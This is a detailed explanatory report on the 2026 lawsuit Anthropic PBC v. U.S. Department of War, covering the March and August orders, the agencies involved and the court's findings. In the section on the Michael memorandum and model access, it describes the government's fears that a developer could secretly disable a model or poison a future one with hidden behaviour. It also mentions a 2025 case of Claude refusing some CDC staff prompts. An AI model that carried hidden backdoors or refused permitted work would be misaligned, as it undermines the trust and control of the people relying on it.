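# Relief ordered in the August 2026 ruling against the Trump administration's ban on Anthropic

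## What did the government do to Anthropic, and what had the court blocked before August 2026?

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* is a lawsuit over the Trump administration's ban on the products of Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic filed it on 9 March 2026 in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are the Department of War (the court papers' name for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon) and other federal bodies. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March 2026. On 27 August 2026 she found it unlawful and replaced her temporary order with final relief. How much the August ruling changed depends on what the government had done in February and March and how much of that the March order had already stopped.

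### How the talks failed

U.S. intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude through the software company Palantir in November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the opinion explaining Lin's March decision. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's usage policy for these models was looser than the one for ordinary customers, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

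Anthropic could not technically enforce either limit or see how the Pentagon used the model, according to Lin's August opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

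The disagreement began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

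The Pentagon's response was mostly about who decides how it uses AI. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and Pentagon officials said that no company would dictate terms on operational decisions. Amodei did not dispute that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, and he offered more than once to help move its systems off Claude if it did.

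By then both sides were arguing in public as well. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and spoke to the *New York Times* about the same subject on 12 February. On 24 February he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and then set a deadline. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as a necessity. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in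 good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The three actions that Anthropic challenged

President Trump acted first, posting on his social media platform Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on 27 February. In this post, the Presidential Directive, he told "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and added that the government "will not do business with them again!" Agencies such as the Department of War, which already relied on Claude, got six months to phase it out. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. The post cited no statute, had no end date, and was not tied to military work. Lin's example in the March opinion was the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer use Claude to design its website.

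Agencies treated the post as an order. The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models on USAi.gov, its AI platform for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access to Claude. The administration had still not issued a government-wide instruction to implement the post when the law firm Wiley reviewed the dispute in April in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

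Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after the President. His post, the Hegseth Directive, ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security." It also barred, "effective immediately," every "contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States military" from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." This second order, the contractor boycott, went much further than the designation. Under it, a company that used Claude to run a customer service chatbot could not also be a defense contractor, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the military. Hegseth wrote that the decision was final and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

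The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, when Hegseth signed a determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a military procurement statute. Anthropic received the letter announcing this "section 3252 designation" on 4 March. Congress wrote the statute with hostile suppliers in mind, and it covers the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum written on 2 March by Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during military operations, and that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk. Negotiations were still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment that "we are very close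 here."

Legally, the designation was much narrower than the two posts. It barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for the Pentagon's national security systems, which are used for purposes such as intelligence, command and control, or weapons. Section 3252 does not let the Secretary control other agencies' purchases or make all defense contractors stop dealing with a company. The government's lawyers accepted this in court, and agreed that a contractor with a general license for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could even use it to write software for a national security system without violating the designation. In practice, the Pentagon read its powers more broadly. In a memorandum of 5 March, its Chief Information Officer told every component to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems and networks within 180 days.

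Anthropic received a second letter on 4 March designating it a supply chain risk under a different statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review that designation. The court upheld it on 25 September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### The legal terms

Most of Anthropic's case against the Pentagon's actions rests on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute under which courts review what federal agencies do. The APA requires a court to set aside an agency action that is arbitrary and capricious, exceeds the agency's legal powers, or skips a procedure the law requires. Setting aside an action is called vacatur, and it leaves the action with no legal effect.

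An injunction instead orders people or institutions to do something or to refrain from it, and a court can punish disobedience as contempt. A preliminary injunction lasts only until the court decides the case. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. When the defendant is the government, courts treat the last two as a single test. A permanent injunction comes with the final decision and has no end date.

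Summary judgment is a final decision without a trial. A judge grants it when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and only legal questions remain. It suits APA cases well because the judge usually works from the record the agency compiled and decides whether the evidence in it permitted the agency's decision. A declaratory judgment is a binding statement of the parties' rights, but it does not by itself order anyone to do anything.

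The remedies can overlap. For the section 3252 designation, a declaratory judgment would establish that Hegseth acted unlawfully in making it, vacatur would remove it, and an injunction would bar officials from acting on it.

### The order of 26 March

On the day it sued, Anthropic asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that is shorter than a preliminary injunction. Lin treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction, which gave both sides time to file evidence, and heard argument on 24 March. Two days later she ruled that Anthropic would probably succeed on its First Amendment, due process and APA claims, but she did not yet decide those claims.

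Lin issued the commands in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's three-page *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), alongside the longer opinion. The first group concerned the Presidential Directive and applied to 17 agencies. Until the case ended or Lin ordered otherwise, those agencies could not implement, apply or enforce the Directive, or any other measure they had adopted in response to it, "in any manner." They could not issue or maintain guidance or instructions to carry it out, so they had to withdraw the notices already in circulation. They also could not take any other action to further the Directive's purposes. These restrictions also bound the agencies' officers, employees and agents, and anyone acting in concert with them.

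Another set of commands, with the same three parts, applied only to the Pentagon and Hegseth. It covered the Hegseth Directive, including the contractor boycott, and the section 3252 designation, including the letter and the determination behind it.

At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that he knew of no statute that gave Hegseth the power to impose the boycott, and that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all." When Lin asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." The government still refused to agree to an order against enforcing the boycott, saying that the Pentagon was assessing the situation and would act as needed. Lin concluded in the March opinion that the government was keeping its options open, and that the danger to Anthropic was therefore immediate enough to justify an injunction.

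The March order also stayed the effective date of the Hegseth Directive and the section 3252 designation. Lin issued the stay under 5 U.S.C. 705, the APA provision that lets a court postpone an agency's action while reviewing it. The injunction barred officials from enforcing the two measures, while the stay suspended the measures themselves, in effect a provisional vacatur. Lin did not stay the Presidential Directive, which Anthropic had challenged on constitutional grounds and not under the APA.

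A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction may have to post a bond, which covers the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to have been a mistake. The government asked for one, arguing that the injunction might force it to spend money on technology it did not want. Lin replied that her order did not require anyone to buy Claude, so the government had shown no cost, and she set the bond at $100. She also gave the defendants until 6 April to file a report describing and certifying their compliance.

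Lin wrote in the last substantive paragraph that the order "restores the status quo." It left every defendant free to take any lawful action that had been open to it on 27 February, before the two posts. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude, and it could move to other AI providers as long as it followed the ordinary regulations, statutes and the Constitution. Whether an agency complied therefore depended at least as much on its reasons as on its choices. It could drop Claude in April because a rival product suited it better, but not because of the President's post, and outsiders might not be able to tell which reason applied.

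Lin delayed the order by seven days, so it took effect on 2 April. The government had requested the delay to give it time to seek an emergency stay from the court of appeals, and Anthropic did not object.

### Which agencies the order covered

The 17 agencies, which the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend also lists in Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*, were eight cabinet departments and nine other bodies:

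- **Departments:** War, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs.
- **Other bodies:** the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Social Security Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA, the Federal Reserve Board of Governors, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and the National Endowment for the Arts.

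Trump had addressed every federal agency, but Lin enjoined only those that Anthropic had both sued and filed evidence about. Anthropic showed that each of these agencies used Claude directly or through another provider, had announced it would stop using Claude, or gave other agencies access to it. This was a low standard, and Anthropic did not have to prove that an agency had already carried out the ban.

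Anthropic had also asked for an injunction against the Executive Office of the President because of its likely role in carrying out the Directive. Lin refused because she had no evidence that the office had done anything to carry it out. She noted in the March opinion that the office still could not work with an enjoined agency to get around the order.

### What the government reported in April

Within hours of the ruling, Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, complained on X of "dozens of factual errors" in it and insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk under section 4713, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for the emergency stay that the seven-day delay was meant to allow. It told the court that it was complying with everything the order did cover.

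On 6 April the government filed a status report on its compliance with the injunction. *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026), a summary of the report by the legal news service MLex, says that the Pentagon sent its senior leadership a memorandum about the injunction on 2 April. The other agencies reported that they had notified their staff and given them copies of the order. According to *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026), a lawyer's commentary updated to cover the report, the government said that it had instructed personnel to stop carrying out the ban, rescinded its earlier guidance against Anthropic, restored access to the company's products across systems and contracts, and directed contractors to reinstate Anthropic's services. It also certified that it was in compliance.

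These are the government's own accounts of what it did, but some of its actions were publicly visible. GSA announced on 3 April that it was withdrawing its February decision and restoring Anthropic to its position before 27 February. Anthropic's models would return to GSA's chat service and to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies buy. Swift (2026) reported on 6 April, in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*, that federal workers who had lost access to Claude for Government were receiving notices that they could log back in.

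In the report certifying its compliance, the government also said the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers," according to MLex. Lin's order allowed this, provided the Pentagon had its own lawful reasons. The appeals court later paused the government's appeal at both sides' request, and the March order stayed in force until the final ruling in August.

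## What did the court order in August 2026 that it had not ordered in March?

In August, Lin declared the government's actions unlawful, cancelled the section 3252 designation and the contractor boycott, and replaced her temporary injunction with one that has no end date. In March she had only suspended the Pentagon's measures and blocked the ban while the lawsuit went on. Most agencies had to change little after the August ruling, because they had been complying with the March order since April. But Anthropic's protection no longer depended on the case still being open. The ruling was slightly less favorable to Anthropic in one respect, because three agencies that Lin had enjoined in March won judgment.

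Lin decided the case without a trial. Anthropic moved for summary judgment on 10 June, the government filed its own motion on 24 June, and she heard both on 27 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. As in March, she issued two documents. In the 59-page opinion, she gave her reasons and identified which agencies had won and lost on each claim. She wrote that Anthropic "is entitled to the relief it seeks," but put the commands in a separate order. The Clearinghouse's case summary and *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker by Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), both describe that order. They agree on the main points, and the commentary is more precise about the agencies.

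### The declaration

Lin declared that the challenged actions violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the APA. In March she had made no such declaration, finding only that Anthropic would probably win. The government kept defending the section 3252 designation for the next five months, but can now do so only on appeal.

The declaration is mostly useful in later disputes between the same parties. For example, if the Treasury turned Anthropic away in 2027 and cited the President's post as the reason, Anthropic would not have to prove again that the post was unlawful.

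The declaration covers the Presidential Directive even though Trump is not a defendant. The government objected that a court "cannot issue a declaratory judgment against the President." Lin replied that the relief was directed at the agencies carrying out Trump's post and did not require Trump himself to do anything.

The APA violations cover the Pentagon's measures and the orders that other agencies issued to follow the President. The Presidential Directive is unlawful only on constitutional grounds, because it was retaliation for speech and the government gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the President had no authority to issue such an order. The declaration therefore does not establish that a president can never tell every agency to stop using one company's products.

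### What Lin vacated

In August, Lin vacated the section 3252 designation under 5 U.S.C. 706(2), the APA provision on setting aside unlawful agency action. In March she had only stayed its effective date, so if Anthropic had lost the case or an appeals court had lifted the stay, the designation would have taken effect again without any new action by Hegseth. The vacated designation can return only if a higher court reverses Lin. Otherwise Hegseth would have to make a new one, starting with the consultation, risk assessment and written findings that the statute and the Pentagon's own regulations require.

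Lin also remanded the designation, according to the Clearinghouse. A remand returns a matter to the agency that decided it. The Pentagon may reconsider the designation if it can do so lawfully, but it does not have to.

The designation consisted of more than the letter that Anthropic received on 4 March. That letter contained two formal findings: that Claude's use in the Pentagon's national security systems presented a supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive way of reducing the risk was reasonably available. There were also a signed determination and supporting papers, which Anthropic did not see until after it had sued. In the August opinion, Lin used "Supply Chain Designation" for all of these documents, and among the papers she cited the Chief Information Officer's memorandum of 5 March. The memorandum set the 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products, applied the prohibition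 to every contract with the companies that supply the military, and required officials to write the prohibition "into all current and future contracts." If the final order uses the term in the same way, the vacatur cancelled that requirement along with the designation. The March order named only the letter and the determination, but its ban on maintaining any guidance that furthered the designation would have covered the memorandum too.

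None of this touched the section 4713 designation, which was not before Lin and which the Pentagon could still enforce.

Lin also vacated the contractor boycott. The government had already conceded that the boycott had no legal effect, but contractors had only that concession and a temporary order to rely on. After the March ruling, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised that contractors might cite the government's courtroom concessions if it challenged their use of Anthropic's products after 27 February. Since August, they can cite a final judgment instead. Lee and colleagues note that the ruling removed the restriction that extended to Anthropic's business with no federal connection, but left the government its ordinary freedom to prefer another supplier, contract by contract.

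In August, Lin vacated the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out the ban, which was the one part of the vacatur with no March equivalent. In March, she had told agencies not to enforce these orders or keep them in circulation, but she had not suspended the orders themselves. The nine agencies are the departments of War, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security, plus GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

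Many of these were not the usual formal orders. At the State Department, staff passed on instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," citing the President. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on X on 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and by the end of that week it no longer offered the models to its staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model, explaining that its use was "strictly prohibited."

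In the last example, vacatur removes the commission's denial but does not grant the request. The commission still has to decide whether to authorize the model, and it may refuse for a reason unrelated to the President's post.

### The permanent injunction

The August injunction is similar at its core to the one from March. It forbids the agencies to implement, enforce or give effect to the directives, according to the Clearinghouse. The most important change is how long the injunction lasts.

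Lin's March injunction ran only "pending final resolution of this action," so her final judgment would have ended it even though Anthropic won. In August she vacated the agencies' actions but not the Presidential Directive, which is still on Truth Social. Without a new injunction, an agency could have relied on that post to issue another order to drop Claude. The March injunction would also have ended at an awkward time, because Lin ruled exactly six months after the two posts, just as their phase-out periods ran out.

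According to Lee and colleagues, the August order also directs agencies to rescind the guidance and instructions they had issued. The government had already reported doing this in April, so the new order probably required little further work. The April rescissions were made to comply with a temporary order, and agencies could have reversed them if the government had won, but a final judgment now requires them.

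The injunction covers five agencies whose actions Lin did not vacate: the departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NASA. All five had begun to cut off Claude, but she found too little evidence that they had reached a final decision. Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access only "until further guidance is received." She therefore ruled for these agencies on the claim that led her to vacate the other agencies' orders, but held them liable on the constitutional claims. A Veterans Affairs employee has the same protection from the ban as a Treasury employee, but only because of the injunction. If an appeals court struck down the injunction and left the vacatur in place, the Treasury's order would stay cancelled, but Veterans Affairs could suspend Claude again.

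The injunction took effect immediately. The government asked for a seven-day delay, as it had in March, but this time Lin refused because the government had shown no harm from more than five months of compliance. Lee and colleagues point out that an appeal would not automatically pause the injunction.

Lin closed the case the same day but kept jurisdiction to enforce the order. If an agency disobeys, Anthropic can go back to her without starting a new lawsuit, and she can hold the agency's officials in contempt. In March she had required the government to report on its compliance by a fixed date. Neither the Clearinghouse nor Lee and colleagues mention a similar requirement in the August order. If there is none, Anthropic will be mainly responsible for noticing violations, which could be hard when an agency drops Claude without giving a reason.

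### March and August compared

| | Order of 26 March 2026 | Order of 27 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Duration** | Until the case ended or Lin ordered otherwise | No end date |
| **Legality of the ban** | Anthropic would probably win | Lin declared the challenged actions unlawful |
| **Section 3252 designation** | Stayed: it existed but had no effect for the time being | Vacated and remanded: it has no legal effect |
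| **Contractor boycott** | Stayed, with an injunction against enforcing it | Vacated, with a permanent injunction |
| **Agencies' own orders to drop Claude** | Agencies could not enforce or maintain them | Lin vacated those of nine agencies and told agencies to rescind their guidance |
| **Agencies covered by the injunction** | 17 | 14, with an exception for the Federal Housing Finance Agency as conservator |
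| **Delay before taking effect** | Seven days, to 2 April | None |
| **Reporting and enforcement** | Compliance report due by 6 April | Lin kept jurisdiction; the Clearinghouse and Lee and colleagues mention no report |
| **Bond** | $100 | None needed for a permanent injunction |

### The agencies that dropped out

The August relief is clearly narrower than the March order in one respect, because the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board of Governors and the National Endowment for the Arts are no longer under an injunction. These three are the agencies left on the March list after removing the nine whose orders Lin vacated and the five she held liable only on constitutional grounds. They match the group she called the "Non-Participating Defendants," the sued agencies that Anthropic conceded had not carried out the ban. She gave those defendants judgment on every claim.

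The change follows from what Anthropic had to prove at each stage. In March, it was enough to show that an agency used Claude and so might soon have to stop. A final judgment required evidence that the agency had acted unlawfully, and Anthropic had none against these three agencies.

Lin had used the Endowment in March to illustrate how far the ban went beyond the military, but it is now one of the few defendants that could follow the President's post without violating her order. This risk is probably small, because the Endowment would be acting on a directive that a federal judge has declared unconstitutional, and doing so would give Anthropic the evidence that was missing in August. If it did so anyway, Anthropic would need to bring a new case to stop it.

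Lin's August injunction does not cover agencies that Anthropic never sued, including the Justice Department and the Department of Agriculture. The March injunction did not cover them either. Her August opinion may well discourage them from acting on the ban, however.

The injunction still covers the Federal Housing Finance Agency, but with an exception that the March order did not contain. The agency regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee a large share of American mortgages. It also controls both companies as their conservator, with the powers of their management. The government argued in a footnote that a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 4617(f), prevents courts from restraining the agency when it acts as conservator. Anthropic never answered the argument, so Lin treated any objection as waived and limited the injunction to the agency itself. The agency's director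 may not ban Claude from its own offices because of the President's post, but the injunction does not stop him from telling Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to avoid Claude.

### What the government may still do

The August order does not require any agency to buy Claude or keep using it. Paragraph 14 leaves the Pentagon free to decline Anthropic's products or switch to another provider by lawful means, according to Lee and colleagues. Lin wrote in the opinion that the relief "does not bar Defendants from lawfully terminating their contractual relationships with Anthropic." The March order contained a similar passage, so the August order gave Anthropic nothing new on this point.

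The Pentagon was already using that freedom. Emil Michael said in June that it had completed roughly two-thirds of its move from Anthropic to competing providers, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported. Lin did not tell the department to stop or reverse the move. She also did not settle the original dispute. The Pentagon can still insist on "all lawful uses" in its contracts, and Anthropic can still keep its two restrictions. If neither gives way, the Pentagon may go without a contract, but it may not punish Anthropic for defending its restrictions in public.

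The injunction applies to the officials who would have to carry out Trump's statements by blocking accounts and cancelling contracts. Trump himself is under no order, so he can leave the post up, repeat it or attack the company in new ones.

Anthropic also received no money. It had asked for a declaration, an injunction, a stay and its attorneys' fees, but the Clearinghouse does not list fees among the relief that Lin granted. It had not asked for damages, which the APA does not allow against the federal government. The August order therefore does not remedy some of Anthropic's losses. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and the order does not compensate Anthropic for that or require the partner to return.

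## Which legal violations did the court find, and against which agencies?

Anthropic won four of its five claims, losing only the claim that the President had exceeded his powers. Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against the company for its speech and by punishing it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found two sets of APA violations, one by the Pentagon and Hegseth and the other by agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Claude. Of the 18 federal bodies that Anthropic sued, the Pentagon lost on four claims, eight other agencies lost on three, five lost on two, and four won outright.

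### The Michael memorandum

The government had little evidence and used much the same evidence against every claim. Its whole rationale is in Emil Michael's four-page memo of 2 March, according to the August opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Two other senior Pentagon officials attached the memo to a joint recommendation, and Hegseth signed the section 3252 designation the next day.

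In the technical part of his argument, Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Claude could "drift," or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party," possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's two limits.

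The rest was about trust, and Michael described a risk that had grown during the negotiations. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and had then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He also said the company had used the talks for publicity and become hostile in the press, and that, finally, its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation.

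Little in the record supports the more serious of these accusations. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander might reasonably object to phoning a vendor during an operation. But Anthropic was offering to relax its usage policy, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other control over operations.

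The accusation about the military operation came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or doubted that the job was right. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it. As Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reported in live posts from the summary judgment hearing, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, insisted that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. He said the details were not suitable for the public record. (Parloff was listening on 30 July, so the date of 27 July given by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse is probably wrong.)

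### Anthropic's access to deployed models

Anthropic answered the technical argument with declarations from its Chief Science Officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its Head of Public Sector. The government offered no evidence against the declarations.

According to the declarations, Anthropic's role ends when it provides a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring feature cannot change how the model behaves. A deployed model is also static, so it does not drift.

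Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one because it cannot patch a model like ordinary software. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the new model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy the model.

The government's argument changed as this evidence came in. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that access to deployed models "is not DoW's true concern." They now argued that the danger was "model poisoning," meaning that Anthropic might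 build hidden behavior into a future model before delivering it.

This argument is better than the first. Harlow told Lin that a buyer can take a rifle apart and check it against the specifications, but cannot do that with a frontier AI model, according to Parloff. Each new version gives the developer another chance to add a restriction without telling the Pentagon. Harlow cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The example did not persuade Lin. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that anyone at the CDC thought the refusals were malicious.

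On hidden behavior in general, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, pointed out that every frontier AI company's models are opaque. The government agreed that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had not shown, and had given no evidence, that the Pentagon's own tests would miss something Anthropic had planted. She did not find that testing can always catch a poisoned model.

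The only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was that the Pentagon did not trust it, and the reasons for that distrust included much of what Anthropic had said in public.

### Retaliation for speech

A company claiming retaliation under the First Amendment has to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

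Lin rejected the government's argument that the case involved only a disagreement about contract terms and no speech. She relied partly on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that a union's bargaining with a public employer can involve matters of great public concern. Anthropic had been publicly explaining what limits it thought should apply to government use of frontier AI.

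The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech. Trade associations had told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI had warned that the ban would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

Most of the evidence of motive came from the government's own statements. In their posts, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." Both men also accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took that accusation to refer to public pressure, because the private emails had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change vendors. Her reading is debatable, since Trump objected that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to obey its terms of service, which is a complaint about the contract. The memorandum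 is clearer evidence, because Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and gave this as a reason to distrust it.

The government's best argument was that the Pentagon "would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly. The timing gives this some support. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February was about contract terms. Amodei's statement two days later criticized the Pentagon's position and refused its terms. The ban came the next day, so the timing alone cannot show whether the criticism or the refusal provoked it.

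Lin also had evidence that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised the company and cleared it for secret work. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government's lawyers had also weakened their own case by writing that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk, and Anthropic's refusal to accept them does not explain the ban.

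The government also asked why the Pentagon would have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking. Lin answered that Michael and Amodei were working toward a deal by email while senior officials were making a public example of the company. She thought the Pentagon might well have signed a quiet agreement afterward.

### Why the contractor test did not help the government

The government has more freedom to restrict the speech of its employees than that of the general public. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its operations well. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended this test to independent contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*. The government wanted Lin to apply the test here because it would then have needed to show only that its legitimate interests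 outweighed Anthropic's.

Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply. It covers what the government does as an employer or customer, such as ending or refusing to award a contract. The government-wide ban and the contractor boycott went well beyond that. She also thought officials had been trying to influence other AI companies and defense contractors by making an example of Anthropic, which a customer does not normally do. Harlow accepted part of this at the hearing. According to Parloff, he said that *Pickering* would not apply if the government were using a general power to regulate, and that an across-the-board boycott would come closer to that.

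Lin then explained why Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*. National security is a legitimate interest, but the ban went far beyond what might protect it, reaching agencies with no national security role and purely private business. The government's conduct also did not fit its stated fear. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, the day after the designation Michael thought a contract was close, and officials later discussed sensitive uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

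Lin was also troubled by how far the argument about trust might go. She asked Harlow whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no. He did say that the Supreme Court had never recognized dislike of criticism as a legitimate government interest.

The government's most useful recent precedent was *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a 2026 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin. The Ninth Circuit upheld an executive order on national security grounds, even though the accompanying talking points included hostile remarks about unions. Lin found that case different because the order itself contained no retaliatory language, while the two posts and the memorandum about Anthropic did contain hostile language.

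### Who was liable for the retaliation

Lin held 14 agencies liable on the First Amendment claim. She found NASA and Veterans Affairs liable because they had helped carry out an order that was itself retaliation. She did not examine what their officials thought of Anthropic's speech.

Harlow had objected to this approach, arguing that the defendants were "not a monolith," in Parloff's paraphrase, and that each had its own powers and should be judged separately. Lin wrote that the government conceded at the hearing that she had to view the challenged actions as a whole. Parloff's notes, which are not a transcript, record a more guarded answer. Mongan said Anthropic would win either way.

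Four bodies won outright: the Executive Office of the President, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the National Endowment for the Arts. They are non-participating defendants, a group that also includes their heads and ten unnamed defendants, "Does 1–10," whom Anthropic had sued in case it later identified other people responsible. The March injunction had covered the other three bodies but not the Executive Office, so the August ruling did not lift any restrictions on the Executive Office.

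The First Amendment ruling supports the declaration against all three challenged actions and the injunction against carrying them out. Lin did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint or punished the company for petitioning the government.

### Punishment without notice

To win a claim for reputational harm under the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, a plaintiff must show that the government both damaged its reputation and took away something it had a legal right to. Courts call this the "stigma-plus" test. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, a state law let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that these people had a right to be heard before officials named them.

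Lin also had a much newer precedent. On 18 August 2026, nine days before her ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon had deprived the technology company Hesai of a protected interest by labeling it a "Chinese military company." The label hurt Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts.

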